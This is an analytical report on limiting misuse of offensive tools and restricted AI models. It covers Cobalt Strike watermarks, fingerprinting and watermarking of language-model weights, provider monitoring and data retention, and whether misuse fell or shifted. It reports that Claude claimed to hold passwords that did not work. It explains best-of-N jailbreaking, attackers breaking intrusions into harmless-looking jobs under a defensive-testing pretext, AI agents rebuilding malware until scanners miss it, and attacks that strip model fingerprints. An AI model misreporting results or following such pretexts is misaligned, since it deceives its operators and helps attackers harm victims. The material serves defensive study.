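The NSO listing was better targeted because it put pressure on one company whose product had known victims and took nothing away from people defending their own networks. Governments that wanted spyware could still buy it from NSO or from rivals such as Intellexa. The 2015 American draft rule for the Wassenaar controls was more like the June order, because it would have covered researchers as well as spyware sellers. Officials corrected that mistake by exempting defensive work, and an AI rule could copy the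 exemption.

A list of forbidden buyers works less well for a public model than for spyware. NSO sells to governments, whereas Chinese AI companies have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to reach Claude. A list of approved users, like the one of 26 June, is easier to enforce. It suits Mythos, whose users Anthropic already vets, but would defeat the purpose of Fable. OpenAI also limited access to approved users at the government's request. Mayer Brown describes a second developer that told officials who was in a small initial group before releasing its new models to that group on 26 June.

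Officials also need a way to judge when a weakness is serious enough to justify a shutdown. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on added capability. Developers have an interest in low scores, so someone independent should assign them.

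Until Congress or the courts settle the legal question, a developer should assume that another order could arrive with an hour's notice. The identity documents that Anthropic now collects from individual applicants for Mythos should let it keep some Americans connected. Company accounts are harder to keep connected, because the developer would need to know the nationality of each employee who uses them. Collecting that information in advance would be intrusive, but without it the developer may have to cut off a whole hospital or power company because some of its staff are foreign.

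## Marking copies so that a leak can be traced

An owner that can trace a leaked copy to a customer can stop supplying that customer or sue. Fortra and some AI developers have tried to make copies traceable by giving each one its own watermark.

### The number in every Beacon

Cobalt Strike's watermark is a four-byte number that Fortra calls the Customer ID. Each time a customer runs the updater, Fortra's server creates an authorisation file containing a new number, and Cobalt Strike copies that number into every Beacon it builds. Hu dates this feature to version 3.10, from December 2017, although Fortra says version 3.9 already had it.

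Beacon doesn't send the number over the network, so an investigator has to recover the implant to read it. Fortra can then presumably look up the licence. Outsiders don't have Fortra's records, but they can see whether two Beacons carry the same number.

Honest testers may not want the same identifying number on every server, because a client's defenders could recognise them from an earlier exercise. Fortra advises them to use a separate authorisation file for each server, which gives each its own number.

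Hu found what is probably a second mark. When a customer activates or updates Cobalt Strike, the licence server also sends a text file of release notes. Two customers' files look the same, but the spaces at the ends of the lines differ. Cobalt Strike calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one space changes, and puts this code in each Beacon. Hu thinks the spacing is unique to each installation and that the licence server keeps a record of it.

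A hidden second mark is useful because someone who removes the number may not know the mark exists. Some people did know, though, and Hu found some pirated Beacons in which the fingerprint was missing or all zeros.

The same field sometimes holds the fingerprint of another file. *Extracting Cobalt Strike Beacon Configurations*, by the security company Elastic, matched the fingerprint in one Beacon to Cobalt Strike's main program file, then used Cobalt Strike's verification website to confirm that the file came from the licensed version 4.4. This shows that the file was genuine but doesn't identify who was running it.

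### What 128,340 Beacons showed

Between July 2018 and February 2022, Hu's employer, the Dutch security company Fox-IT, scanned the internet for Cobalt Strike servers and downloaded Beacons from those it could. In March 2022 it published the settings of 128,340 Beacons from more than 24,000 servers.

Cracked copies usually carried a fixed number, because whoever cracked the program had overwritten the original. Everyone who used the same cracked copy therefore sent out Beacons with the same number. Fox-IT had found intruders' Beacons with known bad numbers in its own investigations. Hu listed the 50 most common numbers and judged that a Beacon with any of them was most likely malicious.

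The watermark therefore seems to have failed at its original purpose. Overwriting the number broke the link to the customer whose copy had leaked, and there is no well-known case of Fortra publicly identifying a leaker from the watermark. But the replacement number helped defenders tell pirated copies from licensed ones.

Other analysts used the numbers in the same way. Stevens (2021), in *1768.py Version 0.0.7*, added a list of recurring numbers to a free tool for examining Beacons. For each number seen at more than one address, the list shows how many addresses and different encryption keys it appeared with. Unrelated people are probably using the same cracked copy if one number appears with many keys, whereas servers that all share a key probably belong to one operator.

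Fox-IT's data are best for catching careless operators. They leave out well-hidden servers, and Beacons so heavily altered that Fox-IT's software couldn't read them. Fox-IT also lost the data for five months of 2019. Hu adds that some cracked copies are hard to recognise, so the data can't show what share of Cobalt Strike use was unlicensed.

### Why the number is weak evidence

Anyone who has a Beacon can read its watermark number, and a modified copy of Cobalt Strike can carry any number. A criminal could use the number of an honest testing company, and an investigator who trusted it would accuse the wrong people. The security company Hunt gives this warning in *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* and adds that pirated copies are so widespread that a match often means little.

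Hunt gives the example of the number 1, which analysts associate with cracked copies. Amnesty International reported it in 2020 in connection with the FinSpy spyware. Hunt later found it on a varied group of servers, mostly in China, and saw no link between those servers and the FinSpy case.

A rare number is more useful. In November 2024 Hunt found seven servers that shared the number 688983459, some with web addresses imitating well-known brands. They also shared an encryption key, which is stronger evidence of a single operator, because a copied public key is useless without its private key. Hunt could still only call the servers suspicious, because testers also imitate brands and have rare numbers.

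A genuine number identifies only the licence holder. If Fortra had looked up the licence that Conti obtained in 2021, it would have found the legitimate company that bought it on Conti's behalf, and questioning that company would still have been a good first step.

### Three different things to identify

AI researchers have developed similar marks but don't agree on what to call them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, found one technique called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. The methods are easier to compare by what they can establish than by name.

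| Method | What it can establish | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| A different mark in each customer's weights | Whose copy leaked | A way to put questions to the leaked model |
| A mark in the text a model writes | Which model wrote a passage | A secret key and enough text |
| A comparison of two models | Whether one was built from the other | The original model, and the other model's weights or answers |

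A developer that gives every customer the same weights may be able to prove that a leaked model is its own without learning who leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) separates proving ownership from identifying the recipient, and further requires that the mark survive changes to the model.

### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted an unknown language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it took instructions in the same format as Mistral's models and did nearly as well as GPT-4 on some tests.

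Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. Mensch said the leaked copy was "watermarked" and in a reduced-precision format, which runs on smaller machines. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

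Mensch didn't say that the watermark led Mistral to the employee behind the leak. A mark in a customer's copy could at best have identified the customer, so Mistral probably needed something else, such as access records or an admission, to identify the employee. It had only a few customers to ask, so it might have found the employee even without the mark.

Identifying the source of the leak didn't get the model back. Mensch doesn't seem to have asked for its removal, and left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and it had better ones, but a developer whose restricted hacking model had leaked could not be.

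### Secret questions for each customer

A model's owner can mark its weights by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The owner can later ask a suspect model the question and check its answer. Unlike Cobalt Strike's number, this mark is hard to copy without knowing the question.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained models to give sensible but uncommon answers to ordinary-looking questions. Completely random answers disturb a model more, and it forgets them sooner. The team put 24,576 of the sensible but uncommon pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with little loss of performance. Earlier methods either damaged the model after a few hundred pairs or used questions that were easy to spot. An owner needs many pairs because using a question as proof may make it public.

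The owner can trace a leak by giving each customer's copy a random selection from a pool of questions paired with secret answers. Suppose the pool has 2,048 pairs, and each copy has a 24.3 per cent chance of getting any given pair. The owner asks the suspect model all 2,048 questions. Each time the model gives the secret answer, every customer whose copy contains that pair gets a point. The customer whose copy leaked should score about 498 (2,048 × 0.243), and any other customer about 121 (2,048 × 0.243²). Even if the model had forgotten a third of its pairs, the right customer would still be far ahead, with about 332 points to 81.

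The researchers used that percentage in experiments with 2,048 copies, in which three customers combined theirs to hide the source. With a pool of more than about 2,000 pairs, the method almost always identified at least one of the three.

Marking thousands of copies this way takes a separate training run for each. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Prompt2Fingerprint*, 2026) instead trained a program that reads a description of a mark, such as a question and a user's ID, and produces the necessary changes to the weights in one step. They tried 300 new marks on each of 15 small models, and at least 96 per cent worked on each model. A mark counted as working if it moved the model's answer significantly closer to the intended one, which is an easier test than identifying one customer among thousands.

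### Marks in a model's text

The usual way to mark text is to use a secret key to sort the model's vocabulary into two lists, changing the lists as the text goes on, and to make the model slightly prefer words from the "green" one. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. (Models actually work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

If the green list contains a share *g* of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of *L* words should contain about *gL* green words. The detector compares that with the number it finds, *N*:

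z = (N − gL) ÷ √(g(1 − g)L)

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-word text should have about 50 green words. A text of that length with 80 would score 4.9. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, require a score above 4, which unmarked text reaches about three times in 100,000.

That threshold is strict enough for one key but not for thousands. If a developer gave 2,048 customers copies with different keys and tried every key on a leaked model, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that at least one innocent customer's key matched (1 − 0.99997²⁰⁴⁸). Raising the threshold to 5 would cut that chance to less than 0.1 per cent.

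The developer of a hosted model can add the mark as the model writes. Someone who has the weights can skip that step, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build the mark into the weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) do this in *OpenStamp* by changing only the model's last layer. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, they detected nearly all marked ones. After a separate model had paraphrased the marked texts, they still detected 91 per cent of those from one marked model and 79 per cent of those from another.

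A text mark would probably do little to trace an attack. Exploit code has less room for a mark than prose because it allows fewer choices of wording, and investigators may never see what the attacker's model wrote. A mark would be more useful in phishing messages and ransom notes, if they are long enough.

### What further training does to a mark

People who download a model often fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own material. A mark is of little use if fine-tuning removes it, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning has long been the main test of whether a mark lasts.

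How well marks survive fine-tuning varies a great deal. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 8,192 question-and-answer pairs into a model, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Over 60 per cent of the pairs survived. In a test with 1,024 pairs, 77 per cent survived, compared with 9 per cent of pairs that used random answers. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that marks made with HashChain, another earlier method, almost entirely disappeared after fine-tuning, while EverTracer's own mark mostly lasted.

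Marks in a model's text also fade when the model is fine-tuned. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the detection rate fell from 54.3 per cent after 300 steps of fine-tuning to 16.9 per cent after 1,500. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model on the Alpaca instruction dataset and could still detect the mark in all of its news articles, but in only 70 per cent of its answers to instructions. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) also found that marks faded fastest in the subject of the new training. Someone who fine-tuned a stolen model on hacking would therefore tend to weaken the mark in its answers about hacking, even without trying to.

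Storing the weights at lower precision, which people do to run a model on cheaper machines, has much less effect on the marks. Bakshi and colleagues found almost no change in detection, and at least 94 per cent of the marks made by Chen and colleagues still worked.

The most durable mark in these tests also made one model's French writing much worse. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) put a text mark only in answers of one kind, such as those in French. After fine-tuning on French conversations, the mark was still fully detectable in all three models tested, while two earlier methods scored between 0 and 0.4 out of 1. But when Hwang and colleagues repeated the work on one of the models, GPT-5's rating of its French writing fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. The original evaluation had relied on measures such as multiple-choice accuracy, which fell only from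 64 to 61 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues reduced the damage by favouring a green word only when the model already gave it almost the same probability as its first choice. The resulting mark is too faint to detect reliably in one short answer, but an owner can ask a suspect model 1,000 questions and add up the evidence. The lighter mark could still pass the threshold after fine-tuning and other routine changes. The text's unpredictability to another model, a rough sign of lost quality, rose by only 2 to 4 per cent in two of the better settings, compared with about sixfold with the original mark.

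Most of these tests involve people who change a model for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studied someone who runs a marked model and is determined to avoid identification. Its attacks defeated all ten recent methods tested and left the model useful. Two of the researchers, Anshul Nasery and Sewoong Oh, also helped design marks described above, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness.

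On this evidence, marks in weights are more likely to expose a careless employee than a prepared thief. The owner also has to query the model to detect the marks, and couldn't do so if a thief sold the weights privately, as Peter Williams sold exploits, or ran the model only on a private machine.

Marking is still worth doing for a developer that never gives its weights to customers, provided the marks don't noticeably harm the model. If the copy in each data centre carried a different mark, the mark in a publicly leaked copy would at least show investigators where to start looking.

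### Testing whether one model came from another

A developer can sometimes recognise its model even without a mark. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the weights of two models. Each model contains many thousands of internal units, whose order depends on the random numbers from which training began. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The matches come out in a random order if the models were trained separately, but if one was derived from the other, most units match the unit in the same position, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

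They tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in its parent's original training. The test also confirmed Mensch's statement that the leaked Mistral model came from Llama 2. Someone could defeat the test by disguising the weights, so the researchers built a second version that tolerates many such changes but gives less exact probabilities.

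This method requires both sets of weights. When the suspect model is available only as an online service, the developer must rely on its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending the same varied prompts to the suspect, its supposed parent and several unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the parent much more often than the unrelated models do, it is probably a descendant. *SetPrint* (2026) alters the questions and compares how the two models' answers change. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests with exact probabilities, but they are expensive to run and require the owner's training data, which many developers won't show to an outside judge.

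None of these comparisons can identify which customer leaked a model, because every customer's copy comes from the same original model. Zhu and colleagues' tests also don't detect a model trained on another model's answers, as Anthropic says Alibaba and others did with Claude. Such a model has its own weights, and the researchers count it as independent.

A text mark might help there, because a model trained on marked text can learn to produce the mark. Bakshi and colleagues describe an earlier method that marks open-weight models this way. A developer that marked its hosted model's answers could look for the mark in a rival's model, although the rival's other training data would probably weaken it.

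## Publishing signatures and watching for misuse

Publishing a detection signature for a leaked tool can protect potential victims, because their security software can then recognise it. A watermark may help the owner find out who leaked the tool, but it doesn't protect anyone from the leaked copy. The developer of a hosted AI model can also monitor what its customers ask for.

### What a signature matches

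The simplest signature is a fingerprint of a whole file. It almost never flags the wrong file, but an attacker can defeat it by changing one byte. A better signature matches something inside the file that an attacker is less likely to change, such as an unusual piece of code. Analysts often write these in YARA, a free rule format. A YARA rule lists patterns of text or bytes and sets a condition, such as a file containing at least three of five patterns. Other signatures match network traffic, and some analysts search for the watermark numbers of cracked Cobalt Strike copies.

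Someone has to obtain and study a sample of a tool before writing a signature for it. A signature also can't show whether the person using the tool has permission. This limitation hardly matters to a company that has hired no testers, since it can treat any match as an attack. It matters more to a security vendor with thousands of customers, some of whom are probably paying for a test at any given time.

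### Google's rules for cracked Cobalt Strike

Google tried to separate criminals from honest testers by the version of Cobalt Strike they used. Paganini (2022), in *Google provides rules to detect tens of cracked versions of Cobalt Strike*, reports that the company's researchers found 34 cracked versions, the oldest from 2012 and the newest version 4.7. These came in 275 different program files, about eight per version, probably because several people had cracked or altered the same release. Fingerprints of whole files would have detected those 275 files but missed any newly altered copy.

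The researchers looked instead for the parts that Cobalt Strike sends to victims. SecurityWeek's *Google Making Cobalt Strike Pentesting Tool Harder to Abuse* describes the product as a collection of utilities in a single file. Each of the 34 versions contains roughly 10 to 100 ready-made attack programs, which makes at least 340 in total, though many may be repeated across versions. Google picked out the parts that identify a particular version and wrote 165 YARA rules to recognise them, according to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*. It added the rules to VirusTotal and let any security company build them into its own products.

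Google wrote no rules for the version that paying customers were using. Cracked copies can't easily get updates, so they were usually at least one release behind, though the gap could be small. The Hacker News (2022) gives the current version at the time as 4.7.2.

A copy's version is only a rough guide to who is using it. Google's rules would flag an honest tester who had not updated and miss a criminal with a current copy, such as the valid one Conti bought through another company in 2021. Somebody also has to keep adding rules as criminals crack newer versions. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks they stopped. The rules cause honest customers very little trouble, though, since a tester could avoid a false alarm by installing the update.

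### FireEye's stolen tools

The American security company FireEye published signatures for its own attack tools after somebody stole them. Its testers used the tools to imitate attackers on customers' networks. According to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), an alert in late November 2020 showed that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. The employee had not done it, and the company found that an intruder had reached the tools.

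FireEye announced the theft on 8 December and published countermeasures the same day. SiliconANGLE (2020) quotes Mandia as saying there were more than 300, and by February 2021 there were more than 500. The countermeasures included YARA rules and network traffic signatures, in formats that free security programs can read. FireEye also listed the known software flaws that people should fix to make the tools less effective, and shared its countermeasures with the US Department of Homeland Security.

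FireEye published signatures for its stolen tools within about two weeks of finding the intrusion, without knowing whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them. Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited up to 213 days after the NSA learned that it had lost tools. The NSA's problem was harder because it needed Microsoft to write a patch, whereas FireEye could write signatures by itself.

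CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) states that the agency had received no reports of malicious use of the stolen tools, and Mandia told Congress the following February that FireEye had seen no evidence of it either. No later report of their use seems to have appeared.

The signatures may have contributed little to this. FireEye (2020) said that the tools contained no zero-days and that it had already released many of them publicly. Mandia believed the thief was a foreign intelligence service with top-tier abilities, which would have had little need for them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, did not expect sudden widespread use, because the thief had not released the tools. The thief could also have altered the tools enough to use them unnoticed. Publishing the signatures was still sensible, although it took some staff time and made FireEye's tools less likely to surprise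 its own customers.

### How attackers get past signatures

Attack tools often let their users change the features a signature would match. A Cobalt Strike user can write a profile that controls how Beacon's web traffic looks. Unit 42 explains that the user also decides how Beacon encodes the information it sends about an infected computer. Two Beacons from the same copy of Cobalt Strike can therefore produce quite different traffic.

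Attackers can also hide the implant in a computer's memory. JPCERT/CC's *CrossC2 Expanding Cobalt Strike Beacon to Cross-Platform Attacks* (2025), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, describes OdinLdr, a program that decrypts a Beacon and runs it in memory. OdinLdr periodically re-encrypts the Beacon with a new random key and stores it elsewhere in memory, so a scan for Beacon's code may find only scrambled data. But it also leaves the text "OdinLdr1337" at the start of that memory, which a signature can easily match until somebody removes it.

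A new tool may have no signature. In May 2022 someone uploaded a file containing a Brute Ratel implant to VirusTotal, which then used scanners from 56 companies. According to Tech Newsday's *Attackers abusing another threat simulation tool, report warns*, none of the scanners flagged the file as malicious.

Sellers of these tools have a commercial reason to make them hard to detect, because customers learn little from a test that their antivirus program stops immediately. Fortra says that Cobalt Strike "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". Anything that makes the product stealthier also helps the criminals who later crack it.

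AI has made it easier to keep changing a tool. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, then prepared it for use. Some of the group's programs also blocked security updates on victims' computers so that new signatures would never arrive. Each new signature used to give defenders some time, because attackers had to rework their tools by hand. Defenders will gain less time if many groups automate this work.

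Signatures also depend on the people who run the security software. An organisation gets no benefit from new rules if it doesn't update the software, and little from existing rules if it ignores alerts. The antivirus program at Ireland's health service detected Cobalt Strike, but the ransomware still ran six weeks later.

### What a victim can see of an AI attack

A victim's security software has little to match when the attacker's main tool is a hosted AI model, because the model doesn't run on the victim's computers and its output varies. Two attackers who ask for a program to copy a database may get different programs, and either could get another version the next day.

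Attackers who use a model still rely on ordinary tools. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese group that had Claude run mostly open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, which security software can often recognise. The group's system also performed several operations a second, which a defender watching for unusual behaviour might notice. But each victim could see only its own part of the campaign, while Anthropic could see that the same group was attacking about 30 organisations.

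### Filters and stored requests

Providers begin with filters, but an attacker can keep rewording a refused request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter that judges each request separately would miss the pattern, but anyone who saw all 300 together would recognise it immediately.

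The Chinese group also divided its intrusions into small, harmless-looking technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to Claude separately. Its members claimed to work for real security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests.

To catch such patterns, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention on 9 June 2026 for Mythos-class models, which include Fable. This lets its automated systems compare requests made over several weeks. The change affected businesses with zero data retention, under which the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing it. Anthropic already kept consumers' data.

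By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. A reviewer can confirm misuse and clear false alarms, which are likely to be common among customers who are professional security testers. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

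Keeping requests for thirty days would cover the roughly three weeks during which the ShinyHunters criminals used one stolen key. It is less useful for finding earlier uses of a technique Anthropic learns about later. If Anthropic learned of a new technique in December, it could not search October's requests for it unless its systems had already flagged them.

### Customers who keep their own data

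Many businesses found this retention hard to accept. Banks and law firms, for example, have strict rules about who may see certain documents, and they have to audit any provider that stores their prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement for such businesses, which the company announced in September 2026. The customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or a stolen login and send any warning to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

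In late November, business customers gained the option to keep prompts and answers on their own servers (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the release as a public beta. In September, Anthropic had said that eligible customers could use Fable with no retention until the new system was ready. Until then, it gave up looking for patterns across those customers' requests.

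The arrangement should work well for a company worried about thieves and dishonest employees, provided somebody there reads the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank can do that, but an organisation with nobody to investigate alerts, such as Ireland's health service in 2021, would do better to leave the job to Anthropic's reviewers. This is possible because each part of the arrangement is optional.

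Misuse is harder to handle when the customer is the attacker. A sham company that had passed vetting would receive the warnings about its own conduct, so Anthropic would need its own information to act on. Under existing zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers, the programs that judge whether a request is harmful, so that it can enforce its rules. It did not say in its September announcement whether it would also keep these results under the new arrangement.

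OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is clearer about this. It describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in which the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still can't read the prompts, so they have to trust the automated system unless the customer chooses to share more. OpenAI could therefore misjudge honest security firms, whose work looks most like an attack.

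Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires human review of flagged requests by default, but in October 2026 Amazon's Bedrock service, through which some businesses use Claude, did not support such review. Anthropic therefore offered the programme on Bedrock only to organisations it had exempted from data retention. Anthropic probably already trusts these organisations, but they are the ones it can monitor least.

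### What Anthropic caught, and how late

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for cyber misuse, about 15 a week. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The number doesn't show how many such accounts Anthropic missed.

The Chinese espionage campaign is the best-documented case. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in with it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

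Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. The bans may not have ended the break-ins, because the group seems to have passed its access to other teams. Anthropic did not give a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed.

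The attackers in the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 also had victims before the company stopped them. Anthropic called these its most notable cases, so they probably involved more damage than an attacker typically does before a ban.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they had obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | Access to a handful of organisations |
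| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer's systems |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 organisations |

The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys and got into a third of the targets. A program switched between the keys so the requests blended in with those of the customers who owned them. The group in Hunan used Claude to look for flaws in a major security product meant to detect intrusions, and found several that nobody had known about. The group still had those findings after its accounts were banned.

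Speed is a large part of the problem. The same team at Anthropic stopped several propaganda campaigns before they had built an audience, because it could see people setting up fake accounts and news sites. It may have much less time to stop hackers. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access.

Monitoring can still reveal things that no victim could see. The Russian group's malware was built to evade security products, but the group used Claude to rebuild it, and Anthropic could see those requests. Anthropic then published the malware's names and other technical clues, which defenders can use to search their networks for the group. Anthropic also learned that a Russian-speaking criminal was trying to access an unreleased Claude model. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and every attempt to access the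 model failed.

Fortra can measure only how long it takes to close an unauthorised server after somebody detects it. An AI provider that stores requests could often measure the full time from the first harmful request to the first warning and then the ban. Publishing the dates of all three for each case would let outsiders judge whether monitoring is getting faster.

### When the weights run somewhere else

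A provider can monitor only its own service. Anthropic notes that it can see how attackers use Claude but not what they do with other companies' models. If someone ran stolen or openly published weights on a private machine, the developer would have no requests to filter or store and no account to close. It could not warn victims, as Anthropic did in 2025, because it would not know who they were. It also could not improve its filters by studying failed attempts.

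The developer could copy part of FireEye's response by publishing fingerprints of the stolen files. Websites and cloud companies could then recognise exact copies. But storing the weights at lower precision or training the model further would change the fingerprints, so this would catch only people who had not altered the files.

Defenders would mostly have to rely on the tools attackers leave on victims' networks, such as scanners, password crackers and implants. Signatures would still catch attackers who used these tools unchanged. Others could have the stolen model rewrite the tools until no signature matched, as the Russian group did with Claude, and no provider would see the requests.

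## Checking whether misuse fell or moved to other tools

After adding controls to a tool, its owner needs to know whether the controls reduced attacks or only moved attackers to other tools, which is called displacement. Fortra's campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike is a good case to check because at least two security companies were counting Cobalt Strike servers at the time.

### An 80 per cent fall in what?

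In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. It gave no starting figure and did not explain how it searched for copies or what it counted as one. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* presents the figure as a fall in use, which is a different quantity because one cracked copy may run on a single server for a week or on fifty servers for a year.

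Fortra also describes the campaign as a response to "unauthorized, legacy copies". If Fortra counted only old versions, the number would have fallen when criminals switched to a newer cracked version, even though they were still using Cobalt Strike.

Recorded Future counts the command-and-control servers it can link to offensive security tools. In its *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025), Cobalt Strike accounted for two thirds of them. A year later, its share was just over half. The company attributes the drop partly to a "slight decline" in the Cobalt Strike servers it detected and partly to having begun to track more tools.

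Suppose 67 of 100 servers ran Cobalt Strike in 2024, and 64 of 128 did in 2025. The number running other tools would have risen from 33 to 64. Cobalt Strike's share would have fallen by a quarter, from 67 to 50 per cent, but the number of servers running it would have fallen by less than 5 per cent.

If Cobalt Strike had instead lost 80 per cent of its servers between those two years, it would have fallen from 67 to about 13. For 13 to be half the total, the other tools combined would also have had to fall to 13, and Recorded Future describes no such drop.

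The British security company Bridewell also tracks these servers, and its *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) finds no sign that anything has "fundamentally displaced" Cobalt Strike. But the report gives two totals for 2025, with more than 6,000 internet addresses in one chapter and 3,944 servers in another. The chapters may use different counting methods, or the larger figure may be left over from 2024, when Bridewell also counted more than 6,000. The smaller figure is easier to use because it comes with a breakdown by tool, and it implies a fall of at least 34 per cent from 2024.

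### How all three reports could be true

Fortra counts only unlicensed copies, while Recorded Future and Bridewell count servers running either licensed or unlicensed ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 Cobalt Strike servers ran unauthorised copies in early 2023. An 80 per cent cut would leave 10 of them. If legitimate testers still ran the other 50 servers, the total would be 60, and if testers had meanwhile grown to 75 servers, it would be 85. A large fall in piracy could therefore look like a modest fall in use. This explanation is weaker if most of the servers were already running pirated copies, as older studies suggest.

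The periods also differ, since Fortra's two years ended around March 2025 and Recorded Future compares all of 2024 with all of 2025. A fall that mostly happened in 2023 would not appear in that comparison. But Cobalt Strike still had two thirds of the offensive-tool servers in 2024, the year of Operation Morpheus, and Recorded Future's count of command-and-control servers for all kinds of malware doubled that year, partly because detection improved.

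Cracked copies probably became less common, since Fortra and its partners were closing servers faster and had automated part of the work. We treat the 80 per cent figure as Fortra's own estimate for the copies it can see. Nobody outside the company can check it without a baseline.

### Whether attackers moved to Sliver

Sliver, Havoc and AdaptixC2 are free tools that do much the same job as Cobalt Strike. If Fortra's campaign had pushed attackers to these tools or to Brute Ratel, those tools should have gained users at about the time Cobalt Strike lost users, and grown faster than attack tools in general.

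Bridewell's figures allow a rough test. The 2024 numbers below are estimates, from its total of just over 15,000 and each tool's share.

| Tool | 2024 (estimated) | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 6,300 | 3,944 | −37% |
| Sliver | 2,250 | 2,381 | +6% |
| Brute Ratel | 600 | 315 | −48% |
| All other tools | 5,850 | 3,632 | −38% |
| Total | 15,000 | 10,272 | −32% |

Migration to Sliver explains little of Cobalt Strike's decline, even though Sliver's share rose from about 15 to 23.2 per cent. Sliver gained only about 130 servers, while Cobalt Strike lost more than 2,300. Even if every extra Sliver server belonged to somebody who had given up Cobalt Strike, that would account for about 6 per cent of the loss.

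Detections of most of the other tools fell at the same time, so the declines probably had a common cause. Bridewell may have changed how it scans, or more attackers may have hidden their servers, which Bridewell says they are getting better at doing. In either case, some of Cobalt Strike's apparent decline would not be due to Fortra.

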